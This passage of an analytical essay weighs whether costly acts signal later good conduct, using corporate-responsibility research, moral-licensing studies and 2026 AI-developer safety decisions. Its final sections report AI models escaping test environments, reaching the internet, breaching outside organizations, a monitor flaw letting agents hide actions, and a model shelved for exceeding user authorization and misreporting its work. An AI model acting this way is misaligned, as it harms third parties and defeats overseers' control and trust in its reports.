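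The number of concerns helped to predict these outcomes, but the total number of strengths did not help to predict any of them. A company with one more concern than another had nearly three times the toxic emissions. Two years after the rating, it could expect 1.23 penalties a year, compared with an average of 1.06, and its chance of a major spill was about 17 percent, compared with 14 percent on average. The emissions were from the same year as the rating, but EPA published them only two years later, so the concerns predicted the published figures more than the pollution itself.

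However, some of the concerns were little more than a summary of the past. KLD recorded "regulatory problems", for instance, when a company had recently paid substantial fines. So Chatterji and colleagues also asked how well an observer could do with the past record alone:

| Information used | Variation in emissions explained | Variation in penalties explained |
|---|---|---|
| Size and industry | 41.3% | 32.5% |
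| Size, industry and KLD's 14 marks | 49.9% | 36.8% |
| Size, industry and past record | 83.2% | 45.3% |
| All of these | 83.2% | 45.9% |

Company size and industry left 58.7 percent of the variation in emissions unexplained. The past record accounted for about 71 percent of that remainder, and KLD's ratings for about 15 percent. For penalties, the past record accounted for about 19 percent of the remainder and the ratings for about 6 percent. The ratings added almost nothing to the past record in predicting emissions, and only a little in predicting penalties.

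Emissions are easy to forecast partly because a factory tends to release about the same amount each year, whoever runs it. Penalties are harder to forecast because a company has to break a rule and someone has to catch it. All the information in the table together explained less than half of the variation in penalties.

One problem with the strengths may be that KLD sometimes gave companies credit for statements as well as actions. A company could earn the "communications" strength by publishing a substantive environmental report or by signing a set of environmental principles. Yet companies with this strength had lower penalties two years later. Companies with the "beneficial products" strength, which rewarded sales of things like clean-up technology, had higher emissions, more penalties and more spills. Neither result deserves much weight, because with 14 marks and five outcomes some associations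 will appear by chance, and about a third of the statistically significant ones ran in the opposite direction to what KLD's labels imply.

The mark for pollution prevention should have been a better test, because it concerned what a company was doing about emissions, the outcome the researchers measured. Companies with the mark reported somewhat lower emissions, but the difference was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

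The results are a good reason not to rely on KLD's strength ratings, but they are weaker evidence that real precautions don't predict later conduct. Random errors in a rating push its measured relationship with later conduct towards zero. A yes-or-no rating also leaves out most of the information about cost, so Monsanto's $130 million programme to cut air emissions could have earned the same mark as a much cheaper programme elsewhere.

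### Good works that follow harm

In *Corporate Social Responsibility for Irresponsibility*, Kotchen and Moon (2012) studied nearly 3,000 publicly traded companies over 15 years and found that companies did more good when they did more harm. The pattern was stronger in industries whose misconduct attracts more public scrutiny. Companies with governance problems tended to do more good in other areas while leaving their governance largely unchanged. Kotchen and Moon interpret this as companies trying to offset the harm, which resembles the insurance motive except that the company acts after the harm rather than before it.

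Ormiston and Wong (2013) tested the opposite order in *License to Ill*. They predicted that good works would lead to later irresponsibility because executives would feel they had earned moral credit, and that the effect would be stronger under chief executives who made a public display of being moral. Data from 49 Fortune 500 companies supported both predictions. Wong told Nealon, who writes for the University of California, Riverside, that the result was "very counterintuitive."

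Forty-nine companies is a small sample for testing such a subtle claim. With that many, a simple correlation has to reach about 0.28 to be statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level, so only fairly strong relationships are detected, and chance can exaggerate those.

Kotchen and Moon's finding also suggests an explanation that has nothing to do with moral credit. Suppose 200 companies have a bad record and 200 a clean one. Each company with a bad record has a 40 percent chance of a violation next year, and each clean one has a 10 percent chance. Good works make no difference to anybody's conduct, but 60 percent of the companies with bad records launch some, compared with 30 percent of the others. The results would be:

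| | Companies | Violations next year | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launched good works | 180 | 54 | 30% |
| Did not | 220 | 46 | 21% |

Good works come before violations in this data only because earlier violations prompted the good works and also tended to recur. Among companies with the same record, those that did good works would have no more later violations than those that didn't. An observer who doesn't know a company's record would still be right to treat its good works as a slightly bad sign.

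Some evidence suggests that praise can lead companies to behave less responsibly. *Do Favorable ESG Ratings Lead to More Socially Responsible Behavior?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022) describes a study of some of KLD's earliest environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings, from the early 1990s. It found that companies reduced their performance after KLD rated them favourably, and the researchers attribute the decline to the rating. Such comparisons always need to rule out the possibility that an agency tends to give its best marks to companies that have just had an unusually good year, and that their next year will probably be more ordinary. If the researchers are right, a company that acts well partly to earn a good reputation may do less once it has one.

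### Size, industry and who gets caught

In 2019 the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives of large American companies, declared that companies should serve customers, workers, suppliers and communities as well as shareholders. Signing required almost nothing of a company and did not commit it to anything outsiders could check. In *Do the Socially Responsible Walk the Talk*, Raghunandan and Rajgopal compared the listed companies that signed with others in their industries. The signatories broke environmental and labour laws more often, paid more in penalties and spent more on lobbying.

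Comparing companies within an industry accounts for differences in regulation, since a steelmaker has more environmental rules to break than a software company, but not for differences in size. The signatories had larger market shares than their peers, so, like J&J with its many subsidiaries, they probably had more opportunities for a violation. The comparison is therefore good evidence that the pledge did not identify companies with few violations, but weaker evidence that the signatories ran their plants less carefully.

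Company size causes a similar problem in KLD's ratings. Companies with more strengths also tended to have more concerns, and large companies had more of both. In the raw figures, companies with more strengths had higher emissions and more penalties. This pattern disappeared when Chatterji and colleagues controlled for size, industry and the number of concerns.

Raters also notice large companies more readily. KLD had flagged 81 percent of the companies that Chatterji and colleagues identified as having the highest total emissions for substantial emissions, but only 53 percent of those with the highest emissions relative to sales. For penalties, the figures were 68 and 49 percent. A medium-sized company that polluted heavily for its size therefore had a fair chance of avoiding a bad rating.

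Raghunandan and Rajgopal found that ethical funds did little better at choosing companies. They reported "barely any correlation" between inclusion in the KLD 400 Social fund or a FTSE4Good fund and more basic data on how companies behaved.

Penalties can also mislead, because they depend on what officials find and how severely they treat it. Hong and Liskovich, in *Crime, Punishment, and the Halo Effect of Corporate Social Responsibility*, examined American cases against companies for bribing foreign officials. Companies with better reputations for social responsibility paid about $2 million less in fines, although their bribes were no different and they cooperated no more with investigators. Hong and Liskovich conclude that this was probably a halo effect, in which prosecutors' good impression of a company's social responsibility made them more lenient about its bribery.

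A researcher who measured misconduct by the size of fines would therefore mistake milder punishment of responsible companies for milder offences. Counting violations only partly solves the problem. If two companies each commit 20 violations a year, but inspectors find half of them at one company and a fifth at the other, the official record will show ten violations and four. If good works make inspectors trust a company, the figures will overstate how well good works predict good conduct. If good works make a company famous and attract campaigners, the figures will understate it.

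Forecasts based on past violations are subject to the same errors. A company that inspectors visit often will have more violations on record both before and after any given date, so its past violations will seem to predict later ones partly because inspectors keep coming back. Emissions data are less affected by this problem, but companies report their own emissions. The past record is still the best predictor in this evidence, though some of what it predicts is how closely officials watch a company.

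### Companies that report their own violations

The most favourable evidence concerns companies that report their own violations, an act few people would call generous. Under its 1995 Audit Policy, EPA reduces or waives penalties when a company finds its own violation, reports it promptly and corrects it. In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, Toffel and Short (2011) examined whether plants that reported themselves were really policing their own operations. They found that these plants later improved both their legal compliance and their environmental performance.

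They also found that regulators shifted inspections away from plants that had reported themselves. Inspectors who visit less often find fewer violations, so compliance could have appeared to improve when it had not. But environmental performance also improved, which makes that unlikely to be the whole explanation and suggests that the regulators' trust was on average justified.

Spence's condition helps explain why reporting a violation might distinguish careful companies from careless ones even though reporting costs little. Suppose a company discovers an illegal leak that would cost $200,000 to repair. If it doesn't report the leak, there is a 10 percent chance that the regulator finds it, imposes a $500,000 fine and orders the repair. A careless company would pay $70,000 on average if it stayed silent. Reporting would cost it $200,000 even if the regulator waived the fine, so it stays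 silent. A careful company intends to repair the leak anyway, so reporting adds little to its costs and removes the risk of a fine.

If the repair cost only $20,000, staying silent would cost the careless company $52,000 on average, so it would report the leak too. Admitting to late paperwork, which is cheap to fix, is therefore weak evidence of carefulness. The evidence is much stronger when a company reports a violation that is expensive to fix and that the regulator would probably have missed.

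The plants that reported may already have decided to improve, but this self-selection matters little to an outsider who only wants a forecast. A more important limitation is that improvement is measured against a company's own past. A plant that cuts its violations from ten a year to seven still has more than a neighbour that has five and never reported anything.

*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) examined when companies keep a promise to police themselves, using American industrial plants covered by the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Plants were more likely to keep the promise when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when the plants had made it without an explicit threat of punishment. Plants with a poor history of compliance were significantly less likely to keep it.

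The two findings about regulators both involve pressure, but of different kinds. Frequent inspections give a plant a continuing reason to keep a promise, because someone is likely to notice if it doesn't. An explicit threat gives even a careless plant a reason to make a promise, which it can then neglect when the threat passes. The best sign of good later conduct would be a promise that a closely watched plant made when no one was threatening it.

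If EPA inspects companies less after they report themselves, as it did with participants in 33/50, it may weaken the surveillance that leads companies to keep their promises. Inspecting plants with good records somewhat less often may be safe, but the findings on poor compliers are a reason for EPA to keep inspecting plants with bad records after they report themselves.

An outsider judging how a company will behave should look first at its past record. A company's earlier emissions and penalties predicted its later ones better than any rating of its good works, and its earlier compliance also helped to predict whether it would keep a promise. The next best sign appears to be voluntary disclosure of a violation, ahead of a display of generosity. The evidence for this comparison is indirect, because Toffel and Short studied plants that reported violations, while the ratings covered whole companies,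 and none of these studies compared the two kinds of act at the same firms.

A company that discloses some information may still withhold the rest. When DuPont joined EPA's 1991 audit programme, it still kept back the cord-blood result.

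## Experiments on whether one good act leads to another

Psychologists have tested two opposing hypotheses about how a good deed affects what people do next. They usually choose at random who does the good deed, then give everyone a second task.

According to the consistency hypothesis, people who have done something good go on behaving well. One explanation is that people judge their own character partly by what they do. Someone who spends a Saturday collecting for charity may come to think of herself as generous and act accordingly. Moral licensing is the opposite idea, that a good deed makes people feel entitled to behave badly later. *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior* (Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024) describes two versions of it. People may treat good deeds as credit that offsets bad ones, or as credentials that make a doubtful act look innocent. For example,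 a manager who has just hired two women may worry less that turning down a third will look like prejudice.

The two versions of licensing predict different lapses by a company that has paid for safety. If licensing works through credit, the company should be most likely to become careless about its other hazards, where a lapse looks less hypocritical. If it works through credentials, the company might become careless about the original hazard, but only in ambiguous cases, such as deciding whether a borderline test result is worth reporting.

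### The original experiments

In 2001 the psychologists Benoît Monin and Dale Miller published three studies that made licensing well known. They let some participants show that they were not prejudiced, either by rejecting openly prejudiced statements or by choosing a Black applicant for a hypothetical job. Participants then judged who would suit another job, in a workplace that seemed hostile to women or to Black people. Those who had already shown they were unprejudiced were more likely to favour a man or a White person, even when the two tasks seemed to have different audiences.

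In one of these experiments the groups differed by 0.87 standard deviations, a very large effect for such a small intervention. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average person who had shown a lack of prejudice then gave a more discriminatory answer than about 81 percent of the comparison group. However, preferring a man in the second task was not clearly misconduct, because a participant might have wanted to spare a woman a hostile workplace.

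Later experiments measured more obvious misdeeds. Mazar and Zhong (2010) found that people who chose environmentally friendly products later cheated more than others. Sachdeva and colleagues (2009) found that people who wrote about their own good qualities gave less to charity afterwards.

### Whether the first act was costly

Rejecting a prejudiced statement costs nothing, unlike withdrawing a product. In *Paying to Be Nice*, Gneezy, Imas and colleagues (2012) propose that people who pay for a good deed take it as a sign that they are good, and then act accordingly. People learn little about themselves from a free good deed, so they are less likely to keep behaving well and may even lapse.

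A laboratory experiment and a large field experiment supported this account. *Altruism begets altruism* notes that Gneezy and colleagues randomly assigned people to make a costly donation, so those who paid were not simply more generous to begin with.

The idea resembles Spence's model of signaling, except that the sender is also the one who learns from the signal. If the idea is right, what decision makers learn about themselves depends on the cost they expected to bear. DuPont's managers expected to profit from substitutes for CFCs, so announcing the phase-out gave them little reason to conclude that they put safety ahead of money.

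Ferguson and colleagues looked for the same pattern across many experiments, using the type of good deed as a rough measure of cost. People who did a good deed behaved better afterwards than a comparison group, by 0.16 standard deviations, while people who only imagined doing one behaved worse, by 0.17. But the difference between real and imagined deeds was no longer statistically significant once they controlled for other differences between the experiments.

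Much of the consistency came from "foot-in-the-door" experiments, in which researchers ask for a small favour, such as wearing a badge for a good cause, and later ask for a larger one. An earlier meta-analysis of this research found that larger first requests produced more consistency, which also supports the idea that it matters how much the first act demands. But agreeing to one request for help and then another is very different from giving up a chemical and then reporting the dangers of a different one.

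### An employer's donations and its workers

In the experiment closest to a company's situation, an employer did the good deed and the researchers measured its workers' conduct. For *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires*, the economists John List and Fatemeh Momeni hired more than 1,500 people for real jobs and varied whether their firm gave to charity. When it did, 24 percent more workers shirked their main duties. For example, if 25 of every 100 workers would have shirked without the giving, about 31 would have shirked with it.

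Chicago Booth reports that the donations went to UNICEF, and that the quality of work did not change significantly although cheating increased. The researchers concluded that working for a generous employer improved the workers' self-image, so they felt licensed to cheat. Alternatively, workers may have expected a charitable employer to be lenient, or resented that the money was not going into their wages.

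These were temporary workers with little stake in the employer's future, and they cheated the firm, not the public. In a related field experiment with more than 1,100 job seekers, *Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility*, the economists Hedblom, Hickman and List found that advertising a job as socially oriented affected which workers the firm attracted. An established company's staff could therefore behave better or worse than List and Momeni's results suggest.

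### Whether licensing survives larger studies

In 2015 Blanken and colleagues combined 91 comparisons from licensing experiments and found an average effect of 0.31 standard deviations. Most of the experiments were small. The median experiment in Ferguson and colleagues' later collection had 84 participants. With two equal groups and a true effect of 0.31, an experiment of that size would produce a statistically significant result only about three times in ten. It would need about 330 participants to do so four times in five. If researchers published mainly the significant results, the published average would be too high.

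*Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?* (Kuper and Bott, 2019) re-estimated the effect with two methods that adjust for such bias. The first uses any tendency for smaller experiments to report larger effects to estimate what a perfectly precise experiment would find. It gave an effect of −0.05, which means no licensing. The second estimates how much more likely significant results are to appear in the data than nonsignificant ones, and it gave 0.18. Kuper and Bott thought the true effect might lie between the two.

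Attempts to repeat individual experiments have also gone badly. FORRT's *Sinning Saints and Saintly Sinners* records that Blanken and colleagues tried three times to reproduce Sachdeva's findings, and that the last attempt, with 940 participants, failed. Urban and colleagues failed to reproduce the finding about green products and cheating. But when the Many Labs project repeated Monin and Miller's experiment with 3,286 participants, it found an effect size of 0.15. With that many people, the effect is unlikely to be due to chance, but it was less than a fifth of the original. The average person in the licensing group gave a more discriminatory answer than about 56 percent of the comparison group, compared with 81 percent in the original experiment.

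Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Moral Licensing*, repeated 22 studies chosen at random from about 110 that they could run online. Random selection kept them from favoring experiments they found least believable. They registered their methods in advance and used two and a half times as many participants as the originals. Of the original findings, 73 percent had shown licensing and 4 percent consistency. In the repeats, only two of 25 findings showed licensing, one of them with marginal significance. Five showed consistency and 18 showed no clear effect.

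Even if neither effect existed, we would expect about one of the 25 findings to be significant by chance. The evidence for licensing is therefore about what chance would produce, while the evidence for consistency is somewhat stronger. All five consistency results concerned environmental behaviour or charitable giving.

The newest meta-analyses differ less in the average effect they report than in whether they find licensing under particular conditions. Ferguson and colleagues combined 217 results from 31,242 participants and found an overall effect of 0.04, which they could not distinguish from zero. This average is hard to interpret because it mixes licensing experiments with foot-in-the-door experiments, which tend to find the opposite effect. Licensing seemed reliable only when the second task gave participants a chance to do something bad, such as cheating, and even that effect disappeared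 after correction for missing studies.

Rotella and colleagues, in *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect*, combined 115 experiments and asked whether licensing depends on having an audience. They suggest that people with a good reputation can behave slightly less well without losing it, and so save themselves some effort. In their data the effect was much larger when someone was explicitly observing the participants. In the table, positive numbers mean licensing and negative numbers mean consistency:

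| Experiments | Effect before correction | Effect after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing studies in earlier meta-analyses (Kuper and Bott) | 0.31 to 0.32 | −0.05 or 0.18 |
| Chance to do something bad (Ferguson and colleagues) | 0.25 | About zero |
| Foot-in-the-door requests (Ferguson and colleagues) | −0.44 | −0.47 |
| All licensing studies (Rotella and colleagues) | 0.21 | −0.08 |
| Participants explicitly observed (Rotella and colleagues) | 0.65 | 0.51 |
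| Participants not observed (Rotella and colleagues) | 0.13 | About zero |

An audience effect might explain why Donnelly and colleagues found so little licensing online. But the estimate for observed participants is based on only 11 results from 546 people, and plausible values range from zero to 0.79. Experiments with an audience may also have differed from the rest in other ways. Greene and Low (2014) found licensing only when participants thought the later misdeed would be private.

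The evidence probably no longer supports a general licensing effect, in which a good act makes people more willing to behave badly later, but it does support a small effect on expressions of prejudice. A larger effect in front of an audience is possible but unproven. The evidence for consistency, in which one good act leads to another, is stronger, but it mostly concerns people who agree to one request for help and then receive another.

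The experiments also give little guidance on whether a lapse would concern the same hazard or a different one. In Ferguson and colleagues' data, good deeds seemed to license lapses in other areas but not in the same one. This difference, like the one between real and imagined deeds, disappeared after they controlled for other features of the experiments. The conditions in which credentials should have produced licensing showed slight consistency instead.

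### From people to companies

In these experiments the same person does both acts, usually in one session. A company may take a safety action and face its next decision years later, with different people in charge, as happened at Merck with its river-blindness donation and the Vioxx trials. Even within the same year, DuPont's Teflon managers had no obvious reason to feel virtuous about what the Freon division was giving up. A board also has to persuade lawyers, engineers and accountants, any of whom may object to a decision that one person would easily excuse.

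The incentives also differ. Nearly half of the second tasks that Ferguson and colleagues collected were hypothetical, whereas a manager deciding whether to disclose a danger may have a large business to protect. A feeling of entitlement could tip a close decision, but it is unlikely to matter much when one choice is far more profitable. The audience effect, if real, would also be a better explanation for a company doing a little less good in public than for a company concealing a danger.

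Moral licensing cannot explain how some of the worst conduct began, because it began before the good deeds. DuPont left the cord-blood result out of its report to EPA in 1982, six years before it announced the CFC phase-out. If Reuters is right, Johnson & Johnson withheld asbestos tests from the FDA in 1976, six years before the Tylenol recall. At most, the later good deeds could have made it easier for the companies to continue withholding the information.

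People who have behaved badly may try to make up for it, which would fit this order of events better. In a separate meta-analysis of experiments that began with a bad act, Ferguson and colleagues found a reliable effect of this kind only when the second task offered a chance to do good. In those experiments, people who had started with a bad act did 0.27 standard deviations more good than a comparison group. Kotchen and Moon likewise found that companies did more good when they did more harm. But a company that has caused harm has a commercial reason to repair its reputation, whether or not its managers feel guilty.

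Licensing is most plausible in a company when one person makes both decisions close together. James Burke ordered the Tylenol recall in October 1982, and about five weeks later J&J announced that it would sell capsules again, although tablets were harder to poison. He may have felt that the recall gave the company some latitude, but the higher profit on capsules explains the decision just as well. Ormiston and Wong's finding about chief executives who display their morality comes from only 49 companies.

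Staff could also plausibly use the company's good reputation to excuse their own lapses, since this doesn't require the same executives to stay in charge. The workers in List and Momeni's experiment had given nothing themselves. In the clearest licensing result that Donnelly and colleagues reproduced, people under-reported taxable income they had earned through a platform with a social purpose. Both results fit Gneezy and colleagues' view that free good deeds are most likely to license a lapse. A withdrawal that costs a company $50 million may cost a laboratory technician nothing, so he could take pride in working for a careful company and skip a tedious check, even if the executives who decided on the withdrawal became more careful.

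Even if licensing occurs in companies, an observer has to weigh it against self-selection. In the earlier example, a costly action raises the probability that a company is careful from 30 to 63 percent. If careful companies have a 10 percent chance of concealing some other hazard and careless ones have a 40 percent chance, the observer should put the chance of concealment at 31 percent before the action and 21 percent after it.

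If the action also licenses concealment by as much as Many Labs found for prejudice, the chances of concealment rise to about 13 percent for a careful company and 46 percent for a careless one. After seeing the action, the observer would estimate the chance of concealment at 25 percent, so the action is still a good sign. But if careless companies found the action almost as attractive as careful ones did, it would raise the probability that the company is careful only to 33 percent. With the same licensing effect, the observer would then estimate the chance of concealment at 35 percent, and the action would be a slightly bad sign.

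## Costly safety actions by AI developers

In 2023 Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner argued in *Decoding Intentions* that AI companies can make their promises about safety believable by paying for them. One of their examples was Anthropic, which delayed its chatbot Claude until March 2023, after its competitor OpenAI had released ChatGPT. By waiting, Anthropic gave up possible revenue and avoided adding to a rush of hasty releases. They thought OpenAI had done less to prove its commitment by publishing a "system card", a document describing a model's risks, when it launched GPT-4. (Toner was on OpenAI's board at the time, so she was praising a competitor.)

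Their report for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, defines a costly signal as a statement or action that will leave the sender worse off if it breaks its word. The delay of Claude doesn't fit this definition very well. Anthropic lost revenue by waiting, and racing ahead a year later would have done it no further harm, except to its reputation.

In Spence's model, the delay signals caution only if a careless company would have found it more expensive. A careless company probably would have, because it would have seen no benefit in avoiding a race. But before ChatGPT, few people knew how many customers a chatbot could attract, so the delay probably looked cheaper in 2022 than it does now. The delay was reasonable evidence of what Anthropic's managers cared about then, but weaker evidence of what they would do once they knew how much a leading model could earn.

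CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* also warns that companies may think about costs differently from governments, and that some signals are unintentional. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) cautions that a signal's meaning can change as companies learn which actions earn them praise.

### From the delay of Claude to the end of the pause pledge

Anthropic held Claude back although no law required it to and no accident had prompted it to. Its later conduct on the same hazard, a reckless race between developers, disappointed some of its admirers. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarizes a critic's claim that Anthropic's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that the company would release only "second-best" models. Anthropic later released Claude 3 Opus and other models it described as being at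 the frontier. Outsiders cannot easily check an impression given in private, but Anthropic clearly did not stay behind its competitors. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (September 2026) called the two models the world's most advanced for coding and knowledge work.

Anthropic had also promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It dropped that pledge when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that under the new policy the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Dario Amodei has run the company throughout, so a change of managers cannot explain the change.

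A pause does little for the public if a less careful company fills the gap, as DuPont did when 3M stopped making PFOA. People can defend Anthropic on these grounds, but this was just as true when it made the pledge, and such a promise is valuable because it applies even when keeping it becomes expensive. Anyone who relied on the pledge in 2023 would have been relying on something the company could rewrite by itself.

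In early 2026, Anthropic acted differently on other hazards, refusing to let the US military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded by designating Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label it had never before applied to an American company, as The Next Web recounts. Refusing a powerful customer is costly, and a company that cared only about profit would probably have looked harder for a compromise. The refusal may also have won Anthropic admirers among customers and staff. But it would be a mistake to use either the refusal or the dropped pause pledge to predict the company's conduct on the other issue.

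### The model Anthropic withheld in April 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not put its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, on general sale. In testing, Mythos had found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities. An early version had escaped a controlled test environment, reached the internet and emailed the researcher supervising it. *The Deferral Trap* reports that Anthropic published a 244-page system card and gave about 50 vetted partners access so that they could fix flaws before attackers had similar tools.

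The action was voluntary, and its gross cost was the sales Anthropic could have made of its most capable model. But Anthropic gave up those sales only briefly, because by 12 June, about nine weeks later, it had released Fable 5, a model of the same class with added safeguards, along with a restricted version called Mythos 5. Anthropic said that the later Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, and that safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology allow it to sell Fable to everyone (NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2* (2026)).

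The general release does not show that the original caution was insincere. If the danger was that customers would use Mythos for hacking, a careful company would sell it once safeguards could prevent this. Outsiders cannot easily judge how well the safeguards work. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) repeats Anthropic's figure that Fable 5.2 blocks about 55 percent fewer legitimate requests than its predecessor. Anthropic may have learned to distinguish harmful requests better or may have loosened the safeguards. The figure is consistent with both explanations because it doesn't include harmful requests.

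Anthropic might have withheld Mythos for reasons other than safety. Calling a model too dangerous to sell advertises how powerful it is, which could help a company that planned to sell shares. Withholding the model also limits the company's liability for criminal misuse. And if Anthropic was short of computing capacity, it might have been unable to serve many customers. It did want more capacity. Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals* reports that it committed in late 2025 to buy $30 billion of capacity from Microsoft.

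A shortage of capacity would be the most damaging explanation, because a company that couldn't have served the customers gave up almost nothing by turning them away. A shortage might explain why Anthropic turned customers away in April, but not why it still restricts the Mythos versions. Mythos 5.2 has the same price and limits as Fable 5.2, so it should take no more capacity to serve. The continuing restriction costs Anthropic little, however, since most customers can buy Fable.

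On 12 June, the American government barred anyone who was not a US national from using Mythos 5 or Fable 5, and Anthropic suspended access for all users the next day. The Commerce Department lifted the order less than three weeks after issuing it, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Anthropic's suspension went further than the order, perhaps because the company had no quick way to check its users' nationality. Still, the suspension was a response to a government order, so it should not be counted as a case of Anthropic voluntarily withholding a product.

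Restricting access to dangerous models has also become more common. TIME reported in April that leading developers were increasingly limiting access to their most capable models (CSET's *‘Too Dangerous to Release’ Is Becoming AI’s New Normal*, 2026). On 5 November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, to a small group of vetted customers (CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*). If every developer restricts access in this way, the practice may still protect the public well, but outsiders can no longer use it to tell developers apart.

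### OpenAI's pauses of August and September 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company had paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for succeeding, of its latest models intended for release. OpenAI cited the attack and early evidence that its coming model Astra might reach "Critical", a level of hacking ability that requires stronger precautions under OpenAI's safety framework. The company was also holding back its largest planned training run.

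OpenAI said that the new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays" but did not quantify them. Fortune (2026) reported expert estimates that investigating the attack used between $4 million and $15 million of computing, and noted that other research and product work continued. Even the higher estimate is about 0.001 percent of the $1.25 trillion valuation at which OpenAI was raising money in November. But the estimates cover only the investigation, and the delay to training probably cost more.

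The new monitoring may be a larger commitment than the pause. OpenAI estimated that it adds roughly 20 percent to the computing needed to run the monitored models. Over a year, the extra computing would equal about ten weeks of running those models without monitoring. A careless company has a reason to cut this expense once people stop asking about it, so paying for the monitoring for years would be better evidence of care than a two-week pause.

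OpenAI had promised to slow or stop whenever it found that proceeding would pose an unacceptable risk, and it presents the August pause as an example of keeping that promise. The promise resembles DuPont's pledge to stop making CFCs given "reputable evidence", because in both cases the company decides when the condition has been met. But OpenAI acted on its promise within weeks, whereas DuPont took more than a decade to act on its pledge.

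The improvements did not prevent another escape. OpenAI restarted its largest planned run on 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating and said OpenAI would release the model with stronger safeguards. On 20 September, 33 days after OpenAI announced the first pause, a research model in training used a configuration error to reach the internet. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reports that the upgrades made after the Hugging Face attack were insufficient.

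This pause lasted 11 days. OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of the restricted environments, repaired the weaknesses they found, and cut training off from the internet. It resumed training on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI described the work on 23 October in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. On 22 October, the safety organizations METR and Redwood Research had reported several further weaknesses from a review earlier that year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the two organizations it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but that they had not verified this.

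OpenAI also kept selling new models during the pause. *Release*, its list of launches, dates GPT-6.1 Sol to 29 September, two days before training resumed. OpenAI advertised Sol as nearly as intelligent as Astra for a fifth of the price. Sol had presumably finished its training, so selling it did not break the pause. A training pause affects revenue only later, if it delays a future model.

OpenAI gave up more immediate sales when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in late September. It said the model was not good enough at staying within what users had authorized or at telling them what it had done. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra was the most voluntary of OpenAI's three actions, since OpenAI found the problem in its own tests. It is a weaker signal, though,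 because business customers don't want an assistant that exceeds its instructions either, so a company concerned only with its product's quality might have done the same. OpenAI was also seeking investors and had just suffered its second publicized escape, and both made releasing the model riskier.

Any company would find it hard not to pause after an incident. Suppose a careful developer would pause after a publicized escape with probability 0.95 and a careless one with probability 0.8. If 30 percent of companies are careful, as assumed earlier, an observer who sees a pause should raise the probability that the developer is careful only to about 34 percent, while one who sees training continue should lower it to about 10 percent. OpenAI's pauses are therefore only slight evidence that it is careful, though refusing to pause would have been strong evidence that it was not.

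### Anthropic's incidents and its delay until January

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three real organizations during misconfigured security tests going back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), Anthropic said it had halted external evaluations of its models' hacking ability and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. No law required this, but a company has an obvious legal reason to stop tests that have just broken into other people's computers. The halt also had a safety drawback, because outside evaluations help reveal what a model can do.

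Anthropic disclosed the breaches two weeks after Hugging Face announced that it had been attacked, when any developer would have expected questions about its own tests. The disclosure therefore deserves less credit than an unprompted one, though Anthropic could have delayed it or described the breaches vaguely. Candour can also draw criticism, and Fortune (2025) suggested that the backlash to Anthropic's openness about disturbing behaviour by its model Claude Opus 4 could make other developers less forthcoming.

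On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic was postponing pretraining, the initial and usually longest stage of training, for its next models. This is the clearest candidate for a safety action that was not prompted by an incident. Anthropic had planned to start in November and will now wait until January at the earliest, a delay of six weeks or more. It plans to use the time to protect the models' weights, the files someone would need to steal to copy the models, and to improve alignment, meaning how reliably the models behave as people intend. It was also moving more than 100 people to safety and security work, including several of its most senior capabilities researchers. It will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*).

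Amodei argued that a six-week delay is substantial when American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The cost depends on what competitors do. Suppose a model will earn $10 billion in profit over 39 weeks before a competitor's better model replaces it. If the competitor's model also arrives six weeks later, Anthropic earns the same profit a little later and loses only the interest, about $110 million at 10 percent a year. If the competitor keeps to its schedule, Anthropic loses six of the 39 weeks, or about $1.5 billion. Google, OpenAI and Alibaba all released new models that November, so Anthropic's managers probably had to expect something closer to the larger loss.

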